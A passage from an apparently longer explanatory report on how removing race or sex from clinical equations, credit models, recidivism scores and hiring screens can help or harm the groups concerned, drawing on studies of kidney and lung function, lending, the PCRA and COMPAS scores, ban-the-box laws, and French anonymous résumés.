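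The multiplier mattered most near the cut-offs for care. In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis start building up waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20, and waiting time largely determines who gets the next kidney. If a Black patient's estimate was 18 without the multiplier, multiplying by 1.159 raised it to 20.9, so the patient's waiting time didn't start until the unadjusted estimate fell to about 17.3. Higher estimates also delayed diagnosis and referral to kidney specialists for Black Americans, who are more than three times as likely as white Americans to have kidney failure.

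Race-free estimates can also be inaccurate. Khor and colleagues cite studies in which leaving race out of the equation underestimated kidney function more for Black people than for white people. This error can also do harm because doctors use the estimate to set the doses of some drugs. But for a patient who needs a transplant, an estimate that is slightly too low is much less dangerous than one that is too high.

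A task force of two American kidney organizations recommended a race-free equation in 2021. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national waiting list, banned race-based estimates from 27 July 2022. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* points out that the ban didn't apply to Black patients who were already on the list and might have lost years of waiting time. A second policy in January 2023 covered these patients. According to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race inclusive eGFR calculations*, within a year transplant centres had to find the Black patients on their lists whom the old equation had delayed, apply to restore their lost time, and notify all their patients before and after the review.

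The equation no longer used race, but the remedy required race data, because a centre with no record of its patients' race could not have worked out whom the old multiplier had delayed.

The largest study of the remedy, led by the physician Rohan Khazanchi, covered 181,314 transplant candidates, of whom 56,344 were Black. HCPLive reports that 21,119 candidates had waiting time restored. The median gain was 1.7 years, and the total was about 51,000 years. When the policy began, the transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings. It then declined slowly, as did the rate for other candidates. By June 2025, 7,484 of the people with restored time had received a kidney, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

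The policy caused no significant change in the transplant rate for candidates who weren't Black. This is slightly surprising, because moving some people up a queue moves others down. It probably happened because the overall transplant rate rose during the study, so Black candidates' gains didn't have to come from fewer transplants for others.

The remedy missed many people. *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List* (Glasgow, 2026) describes a separate study by Jesse Schold, which found that only 32% of Black candidates' listings received credit for extra waiting time, with large differences between centres. Some of the others had no time to reclaim because doctors diagnosed their kidney disease only after their kidneys had failed. Others lacked the laboratory results to prove their claim. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR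 Calculation* found that this was true of 104 of the 274 eligible Black patients at one centre, while 109 got time back. Schold notes that people with better access to care probably had more old test results, so the remedy may have favoured the better-off among those it was meant for.

Pranav Garimella, the chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, told HCPLive in *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* that the gains had levelled off because the policy made up for past harm. He said it is still difficult to get onto the transplant waiting list.

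The choice of race-free equation also matters. Some laboratories measure cystatin C, a second substance in the blood, alongside creatinine. UCSF's *For Black patients, nixing ‘race adjustment’ may improve kidney transplant odds* describes a study led by Elaine Ku, which found that the race-free equation using both substances still left a racial difference in the waiting time patients could build up before dialysis, while the one using creatinine alone did not.

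### Lung function

Removing race from lung tests both helps and harms Black people, because a poor result can qualify a person for some things and disqualify them from others. In the test, the patient blows as hard as possible into a device called a spirometer, and a doctor compares the amount of air with the amount an equation predicts for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Older equations also took race into account and predicted less air for Black people.

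*Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis* illustrates the size of the adjustment. For the Black adults in a US survey, the equation for white people predicted that a healthy person would breathe out 3.5 litres in the first second, on average, and the equation for Black people predicted 3.0 litres. Someone who breathed out 2.5 litres would reach 71% of the first figure and 83% of the second, and doctors often treat 80% as the bottom of the normal range. The equation for white people classed 36.9% of the Black adults as having impaired lungs, compared with 9.3% under the equation for Black people.

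In April 2023 the American Thoracic Society, a professional body for lung doctors, recommended a race-neutral equation, which in effect averages expected lung function across racial groups. Compared with the older equations, it tends to make Black patients look sicker and white patients healthier. The society is still working to speed up adoption.

The main question is whether the lower expected values for Black people describe healthy lungs. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* argues that childhood pollution, poor nutrition and unequal health are more plausible explanations than innate differences. If so, an equation that uses these lower values treats the resulting lung damage as normal. The comparison of body measurements in the previous section found that race can improve predictions of how much air a person breathes out, but it can do this without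 improving predictions of illness.

Two studies suggest that the race term in spirometry equations may have hidden disease without making the test more useful. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* followed patients whose classification depended on the equation. Black patients classed as abnormal only by the race-neutral equation had lung function that changed over time much like that of Black patients classed as abnormal by both equations. White patients whom the race-neutral equation moved from abnormal to normal resembled white patients who were normal under both. *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* found that including race gave no advantage in explaining breathlessness or lung damage visible on scans.

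In *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, researchers applied the race-neutral equation to existing test results, and the number of Black patients with restrictive disease, in which the lungs can't fill properly, rose by nearly 40%. For obstructive disease, in which air can't leave the lungs quickly enough, Managed Healthcare Executive's *How switching to race neutral lung function equations would affect disease classification* reports a projection that 110,000 more Black Americans would have a diagnosis, but so would 2.1 million more white Americans.

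A worse lung function result can bring Black patients disability payments and treatment. Healio (2024) reports a study's estimate that the race-neutral equation would raise Black veterans' average disability payment by 17.1%, or $1.1 billion a year in total, and lower white veterans' average payment by about 1%, or $0.52 billion. The Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned the study's figures, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator*. The researchers also found that some of the 1,399 people on the US lung transplant list in 2020 would have moved up under the new equation, with a 72-year-old Black woman gaining the most.

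The same result can also keep a patient from getting a job or an operation. Harvard Public Health warns that more Black people could become ineligible for certain occupations. Firefighting is the usual example, because recruits must pass a lung test. Surgeons also use these tests to decide whether a patient is fit for an operation, so a patient who looks sicker might not get one. A Black veteran claiming a disability pension and a Black applicant to the fire service could therefore benefit from different equations, even if their lungs were the same.

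### What separates the helpful deletions from the harmful ones

It helps to ask what the race term represents. In Zink and colleagues' model, it corrects for records that are less reliable for Black patients and reflects a real difference in how often people develop cancer. In the lung equations, it builds an old assumption about healthy Black bodies into the definition of "normal". Developers can often distinguish such an assumption from a useful correction by checking the score against outcomes that matter to patients, such as illness or death. Checking it only against the group's average will make an assumption like the one in the lung equations look accurate, because the average already includes whatever damage the group has suffered.

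The effect of removing race from a score also depends on whether a high or a low number brings help. Removing race lowers the number for many Black patients in both the bowel cancer model and the kidney equation. Some of them would lose screening under the bowel cancer model, whereas a lower number from the kidney equation brings a transplant sooner.

A race term's predictive value and the effects of removing it can favor different decisions about whether to keep it. The kidney multiplier had some predictive value but still did serious harm, because it put patients on the wrong side of an important cut-off. The lung term had little value for predicting illness, but removing it could still cause some Black applicants to lose jobs.

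Researchers can sometimes replace race with other factors and keep a score accurate for each group. Khor and colleagues cite cases where this worked, including a calculator for urinary tract infections in children. Where no such replacement exists, it may be better to change the cut-off than the measurement. Mass General Brigham's *Efforts underway to end race based lung function assessments* describes doctors who successfully proposed changes to the American Medical Association's guide to rating impairment, and who warn against relying too heavily on fixed cut-offs. A fire service, for instance, could test whether applicants can do the work instead of relying on a cut-off.

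Ku has studied a race-aware version of this idea for kidneys. Her earlier research found that letting Black patients join the transplant list at a slightly higher level of kidney function than white patients might make access more equal, since other studies suggest that their disease progresses faster and that doctors refer them later. Race would then affect when a patient can join the list, but not the estimate of their kidney function.

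## Leaving out sex and race in credit and reoffending scores

In lending and criminal justice, a high risk score usually brings a penalty, such as a refused loan or stricter supervision. In most of the data researchers have examined, women repay loans more reliably than men with similar finances and commit fewer new crimes than men with similar records. A score that leaves out sex therefore tends to overstate women's risk and penalise them for it. Leaving out race can have the opposite effect. At one large American lender, it seems to have given Black borrowers cheaper credit.

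### Three sets of lending rules, simulated

Around 2017, people in the finance industry told the researcher Stephanie Kelley that their lending models complied with discrimination law but still seemed to disadvantage women. In *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022) tested whether the law itself could be the cause. They used public data on more than 300,000 borrowers from Home Credit, a global fintech company that relies on software and unconventional data to make loans. According to Ivey Business School's *An Interview with Stephanie Kelley*, the data came from a country that lets lenders use an applicant's sex, so the researchers could hide it and see what changed.

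They simulated three legal regimes. In the first, which resembles Singapore's, a lender may collect data on sex and use it in its models. In the second, which resembles the European Union's, the lender may collect the data but may not use sex to decide on an individual loan. In the third, which resembles US law on loans other than mortgages, the lender may neither collect the data nor use it.

Moving from the first regime to the third multiplied discrimination against women by nearly 2.8 and lowered profit by about 0.25%, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*, an account by one of the researchers. Smith School of Business' *AI Bias* reports that in one simulation, letting the lender use sex cut women's rejection rate by 30% to 50% and left men's unchanged.

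The figure of 2.8 depends on how the researchers measured discrimination. They used positive predictive value, which normally means the share of approved applicants who go on to repay. If approved women repay more often than approved men, the lender may be holding women to a higher standard. But the same gap can appear when the lender applies one cut-off to everybody and more of the women are very safe borrowers. The size of the gap under any one set of rules is therefore hard to interpret. Such a difference between borrowers can't explain why hiding applicants' sex made the gap grow, however, because the applicants stayed the same.

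### Why safer borrowers lose

The averaging described earlier has this effect because women have less work experience on average and about 80% of past borrowers worldwide are men. INSEAD Knowledge gives the example of a woman with three years of experience who is as creditworthy as a man with five. A model without data on sex scores anyone with three years of experience mostly by how men with three years have repaid their loans.

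Suppose 1,000 applicants have three years of experience. The 200 women have a 5% risk of default and the 800 men have a 10% risk, so the average is 9%. A lender that ignores sex and refuses everyone above 8% turns all of them away, including 190 women who would have repaid. If it could use sex, it would lend to the women and refuse the men. Ignoring sex also reduces the lender's profit, because it loses the interest those 190 women would have paid.

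Under the second regime, the lender can partly correct the error by rebalancing its training data. It deletes some of the men's records or adds more of the women's until the data contain equal numbers of each. In the example, the average risk would fall to 7.5%, so the lender would accept all 1,000 applicants. The women would get their loans, but so would the 800 men, 80 of whom would default. Kelley and colleagues found that rebalancing reduced discrimination, with varying losses of profit and accuracy. So did using sex only to choose a model's general settings, such as the number of variables it includes.

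A lender under the third regime has no record of applicants' sex, but if it also operates in a country like Singapore, it can train a second model there to guess sex from the rest of an application. In the simulation, these guesses were up to 91% accurate, and using them cut discrimination by almost 70% and raised profit by 0.15%. The researchers describe their remedies as legally permissible, but a regulator might see little difference between using an applicant's sex and using such an accurate guess. A lender could also use the same guesses to turn women away.

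Machine-learning models discriminated less than logistic regression under all three regimes, according to the Smith School of Business paper *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending* (2022). The harm in logistic regression came directly from the missing variable, while in the machine-learning models it came from the training process, which built and selected different inputs once sex was removed. The process also dropped some inputs because they help predict repayment only in combination with sex.

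An earlier experiment with a bank in the Dominican Republic is often cited alongside this one. MIT Technology Review's *There's an easy way to make lending fairer for women* (2019) reported preliminary results for 20,000 people on low incomes, half of them women. When the researchers trained a model on women's repayment records alone, 93% of the women qualified for more credit than under a single model for both sexes. This isn't a clean test of leaving sex out, because by the magazine's account the single model also had data on gender, so the experiment compared two ways of using sex. It suggests that adding sex as one more input may not be enough if men's and women's credit histories predict repayment differently.

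Both studies are simulations. They estimate what a lender would do under different rules, and neither followed women who received the extra loans.

### An audit of real loans

In 2019 the entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained that the Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. Goldman Sachs, which managed the card, replied that it did not know applicants' sex. New York's financial regulator later found no violation of fair lending law. The case shows that a lender can produce an odd result without knowing applicants' sex, but it does not show that the missing information caused the result. To establish that, an outsider would need the lender's data and a record of who repaid.

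Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, obtained such data from a large US fintech platform. Their main dataset covers 79,251 three-year personal loans made in 2019, with every repayment and all the information the lender's software used to assess risk. The software approved and priced loans without human involvement. It used neither race nor sex, and the lender had no record of either, so the audit uses probabilities inferred from borrowers' names and, for race, also from where they live.

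The audit tests for discrimination by comparing profits, a method that goes back to the economist Gary Becker. A lender that charges each borrower according to risk should earn about the same return from every group. If it earns more from one group, it is probably charging that group too much for its risk. The researchers measured profit by the internal rate of return, the annual interest rate at which the repayments, discounted to the date of the loan, equal the amount lent.

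Comparing default rates would be less reliable than comparing profits. Suppose a lender judges everybody's risk perfectly and accepts anyone whose chance of default is below 10%. If one group has many members at 9% and another has many at 2%, the first will default more often, even though the lender has treated both correctly. Comparing profits largely avoids this problem because riskier borrowers pay higher interest.

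Loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3% and 8.8%, and loans to Black borrowers 7.7%. So, relative to their risk, the lender was charging men less than women, and Black borrowers less than the other three groups.

Coots and colleagues checked two innocent explanations for the lower returns from men and Black borrowers. These borrowers were among the riskiest groups, and the lender was aiming for higher returns from them, so it wasn't accepting lower returns because they were safer. The same gaps appeared when the researchers used a second dataset of about 125,000 applications to estimate what the lender would have earned if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first asked for. This suggests the gaps didn't arise because these borrowers shopped around more and accepted only good offers.

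The remaining explanation is miscalibration. The lender withheld its own risk scores, so the researchers built a blind model from the same inputs. It clearly understated Black borrowers' risk of default and slightly overstated women's. The lender's actual interest rates showed the same pattern. Among people charged the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

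Adding race and sex to the model corrected both errors, with these effects on approvals and interest rates:

| Group | Change in approval rate | Change in average interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Women | +1.5 percentage points | Almost none |
| Men | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Black borrowers | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| Other racial groups | +1 point | Almost none |

Judging by access to credit and its price, the rule against using sex harms this lender's female applicants, and the rule against using race helps its Black applicants, except those who go on to default. The two effects should partly cancel out for Black women. A law that let lenders use sex but not race might help women and keep most of the benefit to Black borrowers, although Black men would probably pay a little more.

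The effects are also smaller than one would expect from the simulation by Kelley and colleagues. A gain of 1.5 percentage points in women's approvals would match a 30% to 50% cut in rejections only if the lender had been rejecting 3% to 5% of women. The two attributes also added little to the model's overall accuracy. When a borrower who defaulted was compared with one who repaid, the model without the attributes gave the defaulter the higher risk score 66.5% of the time, and the model with them did so 66.7% of the time.

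The audit tests prices, so it can't detect a lender that unfairly refuses some applicants and charges the rest correctly. Inferring race from names and addresses may hide part of the racial gap. The calibration results come from a reconstruction of the lender's model, and one lender's customers may not resemble another's. The researchers still expect similar results elsewhere, because other studies have found that credit scores understate risk for Black borrowers and overstate it for women with poor credit.

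They also argue that such a lender faces the dilemma Xiang described, risking disparate impact if it leaves the gaps in profit alone and disparate treatment if it corrects them directly. The first risk has fallen under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act since the April 2026 rule.

### When hiding race might widen the gap

Legal scholars have argued that hiding race from lenders can also raise the price of credit for minority borrowers. Their argument depends on an input being less accurate for one group, as Zink and colleagues found with family history. If minority borrowers use finance companies more often, and credit agencies count repaying those loans for less than repaying a bank, then their credit scores understate how reliable they are. A lender that knew an applicant's race could correct for this, but a lender that didn't know it could not, so the gap in prices would grow.

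A simulation of mortgage lending combined real applications made in Boston in 1990 with simulated defaults, and assumed that race had no direct effect on whether people defaulted. Removing race from a machine-learning model left most of the gap in predicted risk between white, Black and Hispanic applicants. Also removing the ten variables most closely correlated with race narrowed the gap but did not close it, because the remaining inputs together still acted as a proxy for race.

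The argument about credit scores holds if the scores overstate a group's risk, but the findings that Coots and colleagues cite suggest that the scores understate risk for Black borrowers in the United States. One input can overstate a group's risk even when the score as a whole understates it. A lender needs repayment data to tell whether the score is too high or too low overall.

### Women's risk of reoffending

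American probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) to decide how closely to supervise people convicted of federal crimes and what services to offer them. The score doesn't take sex into account. Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment* summarises a 2016 study by Jennifer Skeem, John Monahan and Christopher Lowenkamp, who tested the tool on 14,310 people. Among those with scores from 10 to 12, classed as "moderate" risk, 52% of the men and 37% of the women reoffended. Overall, men were 1.53 times as likely as women with the same score to be arrested for any crime, and 2.27 times as likely to be arrested for a violent one.

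Because most people under federal supervision are men, a combined estimate will be close to the men's rate. In another study of the federal system, women made up about 15% of the sample. If they made up the same share of the moderate group, its overall rate would be just under 50%, which would overstate the women's risk by about 13 percentage points and understate the men's by about 2.

The tool ranked people well within each sex, so its questions were not the problem. Skeem and colleagues suggest keeping the questions but interpreting the scores separately for each sex, so that an officer knows that "moderate" means 37% for a woman and 52% for a man. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that some places, including Wisconsin, have adopted separate tools for men and women.

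Leaving sex out of the federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment caused a large calibration error, but leaving out race caused none. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment Research Compendium* (2018) describes a study of 34,794 people in which a given score meant about the same probability of rearrest for Black and white people. Black people had higher scores on average, mostly because they had longer criminal records.

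Including an attribute doesn't guarantee calibration either. The PCRA uses age, yet it overstated the risk of people over 40 and understated that of people aged 25 or under. A tool that simply gave women fewer points might make a similar mistake. Skeem and colleagues acknowledge they don't know whether tools that include sex overstate women's risk any less.

All of these figures count arrests, not crimes. If police are less likely to arrest a woman than a man for the same offence, the figures overstate the difference in risk. This seems less likely to explain the gap in violent crime, where arrests are generally a better guide to behaviour.

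The harm also depends on what officials do with the score. Federal judges don't use the PCRA in sentencing, so a woman with an inflated score is more likely to face extra supervision than extra time in prison. That supervision may bring her little benefit, since low-risk people were no more likely to reoffend after the federal system began supervising them less intensively.

### State v. Loomis

Wisconsin allows judges to see risk scores at sentencing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a commercial tool called COMPAS, which takes sex into account. Eric Loomis's trial judge had ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history under supervision and risk assessments that suggested he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". Loomis argued, among other things, that using the score violated his right to due process because it based his sentence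 partly on his sex.

The court rejected this argument for two reasons. It accepted that men reoffend more often than women, and concluded that a tool that ignored the difference would misclassify both sexes. In its view, the tool used sex to be accurate, not to discriminate, and accuracy benefits defendants as well as the justice system. The court also found that Loomis had not proved that the trial judge actually relied on his sex. The judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

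The first reason is weaker than it looks, because the court didn't know how COMPAS used sex. Its maker treated the method as a trade secret. Loomis said the tool counted being male as a risk factor. The state said the tool asked men and women the same questions and then compared each person with others of the same sex.

These methods could have opposite effects. Counting maleness as a risk factor lowers women's scores relative to men's, which the evidence on reoffending would justify. Comparing women only with other women could raise their scores. On the PCRA, women scored slightly lower than men on average. If the difference is similar on COMPAS, a woman whose answers would be average for a man would rank above roughly 63% of women. She would look riskier than a man who gave the same answers, although she is probably less likely to reoffend. The court approved both methods for the sake of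 accuracy, before anyone had completed a study of how well COMPAS predicted reoffending in Wisconsin.

The court did restrict how judges may use the scores. They may not use one to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely in the community. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report containing a score must include a list of warnings, none of which mentions sex. One warning is that some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately labels minority offenders as high-risk. The court had cited an analysis of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, which found that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as higher-risk far more often than white ones. COMPAS's maker disputed the analysis.

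*Loomis* did not decide whether the constitutional guarantee of equal protection allows a state to use sex in this way, because Loomis did not raise that claim. He did cite *Craig v. Boren*, a 1976 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21. Oklahoma had statistics on young men's drinking, but the Court held that such generalisations about a group did not justify the law. An equal protection challenge to a sex-aware risk score would probably come from a man, since men's scores rise when the tool stops overstating women's risk.

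## Hiding information from employers

An employer who can't ask about something may instead guess it from the group the applicant seems to belong to. Economists call it statistical discrimination when someone judges a person by their group's average because information about that person is missing. Hiding the applicant's group prevents the guess, but it can also keep a sympathetic employer from seeing that a weak-looking work history has a good explanation.

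### Ban the box

The best-studied example concerns criminal records. Many American job application forms have a box to tick if the applicant has a criminal conviction. "Ban the box" laws remove it. Employers can still check later, after a first interview in New Jersey or after a conditional job offer in New York City. Supporters hoped that employers would find it harder to reject someone they had already met, and that Black men would benefit most because they are more likely to have records. These laws are not silence rules about race, but they are relevant here because they hide a fact about the applicant while employers can still guess the applicant's race from a name or see it at an interview.

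Hiding convictions from employers can backfire. Suppose that 25% of Black applicants and 5% of white applicants have a conviction, and that an employer won't interview anyone it thinks is more than 20% likely to have one. If the application form asks about convictions, the employer interviews the 75% of Black applicants and 95% of white applicants who have none. If the form doesn't ask, the employer guesses from race and interviews every white applicant and no Black ones. It could check records later, but guessing saves it from spending time on interviews with people it would eventually reject.

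US employment law forbids employers to use race in this way, even when the statistics are accurate, but the rule is hard to enforce. *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (Agan and Starr, 2018) tested whether employers do it anyway. Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after each place banned the box in 2015. The jobs were entry-level, mostly at restaurant and retail chains. Each store received a pair of applications, one with a distinctly Black name and one with a distinctly white name. The researchers randomly varied whether each applicant had a felony conviction, a one-year gap in employment, or a GED (a certificate for people who didn't finish high school). They used employers that had never asked about records as a comparison group, to account for other changes over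 the same months.

*Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box* is a summary from J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials. It reports that employers whose forms had a box asking about convictions called back 8.2% of applicants with a conviction and 13.4% of those without. The table shows what happened at the companies that had to remove the box.

| Applicants | Callback rate before | Callback rate after |
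|---|---|---|
| White | 11.5% | 14.8% |
| Black | 10.7% | 10.4% |

White applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the ban and 43% more after it. White applicants with convictions gained the most, and Black applicants without convictions lost the most.

The average callback rate for Black applicants hardly changed, but that small change may understate the harm the laws did, because about half of the fictitious applicants had a conviction, a much larger share than in the general population. If a conviction lowered the callback rate by the same amount for both races, the rate for Black applicants without one fell from roughly 13% to 10.4%, and the rate for those with one rose from roughly 8% to 10.4%. In a pool where only a quarter have convictions, the average would have fallen from about 12% to 10.4%.

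The employers also seem to have guessed badly. *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (Agan and Starr, 2016), an earlier version of the study, cites an estimate that 25% of Black Americans and 6% of other Americans have a felony conviction. Since a conviction lowered an applicant's chance of a callback by 5.2 percentage points, accurate guessing should have widened the racial gap in callbacks by about one point (5.2 × 0.19). It widened by 3.6 points, as if employers believed that the two conviction rates differed by almost 70 points. This calculation is rough because young men looking for low-wage work may have different conviction rates from the whole population. The employers also ignored a better clue. Having a GED predicts a criminal record much more strongly than race does, yet applicants with a GED got as many callbacks as those with a high school diploma.

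The experiment is strong evidence that employers made racial guesses, at least in these jobs and in roughly the first five months after each law took effect. It can't show who was hired, because the applicants were fictitious.

### From callbacks to jobs

A wider gap in callbacks need not lower employment, because an applicant ignored by one restaurant may find work at another. In *The unintended consequences of “ban the box”*, Doleac and Hansen (2018) estimated the effect on employment using data from 2004 to 2014 from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey. States and cities adopted their laws at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in places with a law to changes in places that didn't yet have one. They focused on men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree, the group most likely to have left prison recently. After a law was adopted, Black men in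 this group were 3.4 percentage points less likely to have a job, a relative fall of 5.1%. The estimated fall for Hispanic men was 2.3 points, with weaker statistical support.

The details fit the theory that employers were guessing who had been in prison. The fall in employment was larger among men who hadn't finished high school, who are more likely to have been in prison recently. It was also larger when unemployment was high and employers could more easily turn a whole group away, and smaller in the South, where avoiding young Black men would exclude much of the workforce. Older Black men without degrees became more likely to have a job. An employer who simply disliked Black workers would have had no reason to replace younger ones with older ones.

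Emsellem and Avery (2016), in *Racial Profiling in Hiring*, responded to early versions of both studies for the National Employment Law Project, a group that campaigns for workers' rights and supports these laws. They mainly object that the studies blame the ban for what racist employers do, and they argue that governments should keep it and enforce the law against racial discrimination. They are right about who is to blame, but the ban may still leave Black applicants worse off. If nobody can catch an employer who never calls them, then combining the ban with perfect enforcement of discrimination law isn't feasible.

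Emsellem and Avery also point to places where the policy seems to work. The District of Columbia hired 33% more people with records after its law took effect in 2014, and Durham, North Carolina, hired seven times as many within four years. These figures measure the laws' main aim, hiring people with records, but not what happened to Black applicants with clean records. County Health Rankings' *Ban the Box*, a review of the evidence, cautions that other changes may explain such increases, and notes that a Massachusetts reform that included a ban appears to have reduced employment among people with records.

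Their objections to the numbers are stronger. Doleac and Hansen found gains for older Black men without degrees and for young Black women with degrees, and these two groups together outnumber the young men who lost work. So the laws may have shifted work among Black Americans without reducing the total. Most of the laws at that time also covered only state and local government jobs, about 13% of the workforce, so a 5% fall in a group's overall employment looks like a very large effect.

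The critique is less convincing about the field experiment. Emsellem and Avery note that in New York City the difference in callbacks between Black and white applicants was not statistically significant. But that figure combines applications from before and after the ban. The Agan and Starr draft they were criticising reported that the ban had a fairly similar effect in both places and that New York had started out more favourable to Black applicants.

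Other researchers have found benefits. Craigie's national study, which looked only at public employment, found that people with records benefited and that public employers did not fall back on racial stereotypes, according to CCRC's *New national study finds ban-the-box policies generally effective*. Craigie accepts that the evidence is mixed once private employers are included. Emsellem and Avery cite research in which employment rose by 4% in high-crime neighbourhoods and also rose among Black men. Doleac and Hansen reply that this research relied on a survey that changed its employment questions in 2008, and that it didn't separate people by age or education, so gains for some Black men could hide losses for others.

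Oregon's ban-the-box law seems to have helped only white people with records. CLEAR's *Ban Box Policies and Unintended Discriminatory Effects*, a US Department of Labor review, describes a 2021 study that compared formerly incarcerated people in Oregon with those in 11 other western states. After the ban, employment rose among the white people and fell among the Black people. In Agan and Starr's experiment, by contrast, Black applicants with convictions gained a little. The Oregon results may also reflect other changes in the state between 2015 and 2017.

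The evidence that these laws reduce employment among young Black men has weakened since 2020. In *Ban-the-Box Laws*, Kaestner and Wang (2024) used the same survey as Doleac and Hansen but extended the analysis to 2019, when 68% of young men without degrees lived somewhere with a ban. They estimated that bans lowered young Black men's employment by three to four percentage points up to 2014, similar to the earlier finding, and raised it by two points after that. The effect over the whole period was not statistically significant. The early fall came mainly from laws that covered only state government jobs, and there are too few of those jobs to explain it easily. Kaestner and Wang suspect that it was a statistical accident, although they also mention that falling unemployment could have made employers less choosy.

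In *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, Burton and Wasser (2025) found that Doleac and Hansen had recorded some of the laws incorrectly. Correcting the errors made little difference to the results from the Current Population Survey. But after the corrections, they found no evidence of an effect in the American Community Survey, which is much larger and should detect an effect of that size more easily. They couldn't fully explain why the two surveys gave different results.

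Employers can stereotype applicants without lowering a group's employment. Some employers ignore the ban. Kaestner and Wang cite a survey in which 21% of businesses in the Minneapolis–St Paul area still asked about records on their forms in 2016. Others may run a background check early without disclosing it. And in a strong job market, a man who is turned down for one interview will often get another. He still loses time and perhaps a better job, but a survey that records only whether he is working would not detect those losses.

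Bans on employer credit checks raise the same problem. EconoFact, an economics website, reports that these bans lower Black jobseekers' chances of finding work by 7% to 16%, though they would seem likely to help Black applicants if those applicants have worse credit histories on average. By contrast, allowing employers to test for drugs raises employment among Black men with little education by 7% to 30%, apparently because those who don't use drugs can prove it. Doleac and Hansen conclude from research on personality tests that accurate information helps a group when it is more favorable than what employers would otherwise have assumed. Minority applicants can therefore benefit from a test even when they score worse than white applicants, if employers had expected them to score worse still. In the study of personality tests, at a national retail chain, Black applicants did have lower scores,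 but testing did not change the racial mix of the staff.

### Anonymous résumés in France

An employer who can't see an applicant's name or address has much less information for guessing the applicant's race. J-PAL's summary of the American experiment suggests hiding names as a possible remedy, though nobody had tested it alongside a ban in the United States. France had already tried anonymous résumés without such a ban.

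After the 2005 riots in the suburbs of Paris and other cities, France passed a law requiring firms with more than 50 employees to recruit from anonymous résumés, but the government never issued the regulations needed to enforce it. In 2009, the government launched a voluntary trial through Pôle Emploi, the state employment agency. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluates that trial.

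J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)* describes the design. Pôle Emploi invited firms of this size that had asked it to screen applicants for them, and 1,005 of them (62%) agreed to take part. For each vacancy, an agent chose a set of suitable candidates. The firm then received, at random, either their ordinary résumés or versions without the name, address, sex, nationality, photograph, age, marital status and number of children. The researchers followed 1,268 candidates and counted them as minority candidates if they were immigrants, had immigrant parents or lived in a deprived neighbourhood.

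The interview rate for minority candidates was 2.4 percentage points below everyone else's with ordinary résumés and 13 points below with anonymous ones. The gap in hiring also widened, by 3.7 points. Firms held as many interviews as before, so the interviews that minority candidates lost went to other candidates. The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, reported early results in which a minority candidate's chance of an interview fell from one in 10 to one in 22, while other candidates' chances rose from one in eight to one in six.

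The early results also showed that male recruiters tended to choose men, female recruiters women and young recruiters young people, and that anonymizing résumés weakened these preferences. Women applying to male recruiters therefore probably benefited from the procedure, even though it hurt minority candidates.

J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* reports that, with ordinary résumés, the firms that volunteered were twice as likely to interview minority candidates as the firms that declined. Many of the volunteers seem to have been trying to help these candidates, which they could not do when résumés were anonymous.

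Minority candidates in the trial had more gaps in employment, and one way the participating firms had helped them was by holding these gaps against them less. This can be good judgement as well as generosity, because if employers discriminate against a group, more of its capable members will have spent time out of work, so a gap is weaker evidence about their ability.

Suppose 100 minority candidates and 400 others apply for jobs, and half of each group are strong workers. Among the minority candidates, 20 strong workers and 30 weak ones have a gap in their résumés, so a minority candidate with a gap has a 40% chance of being strong. Among the others, 20 strong workers and 80 weak ones have a gap, so the chance is 20%. Once the résumés are anonymous, an employer sees 150 people with gaps, of whom 40 are strong, so each has about a 27% chance of being strong. An employer who interviews anyone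 with at least a 30% chance would now reject all the minority candidates with gaps, including the 20 strong ones. Candidates without a gap have a 60% chance of being strong in both groups, so anonymity doesn't change how the employer judges them.

A program trained on these 500 résumés without names would make the same mistake. The hiring model described earlier did so when it no longer had data on gender and so could not adjust for women's shorter experience.

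The French government abandoned the policy in 2015, citing the trial's results along with the cost and difficulty of running such a scheme. The trial was good evidence against a voluntary scheme, which attracts the firms that need it least, but much weaker evidence against the compulsory scheme in the 2006 law. The firms that declined to take part treated minority candidates worse when they could see candidates' names, so anonymity might have helped minority candidates at those firms.

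### Where anonymity helped

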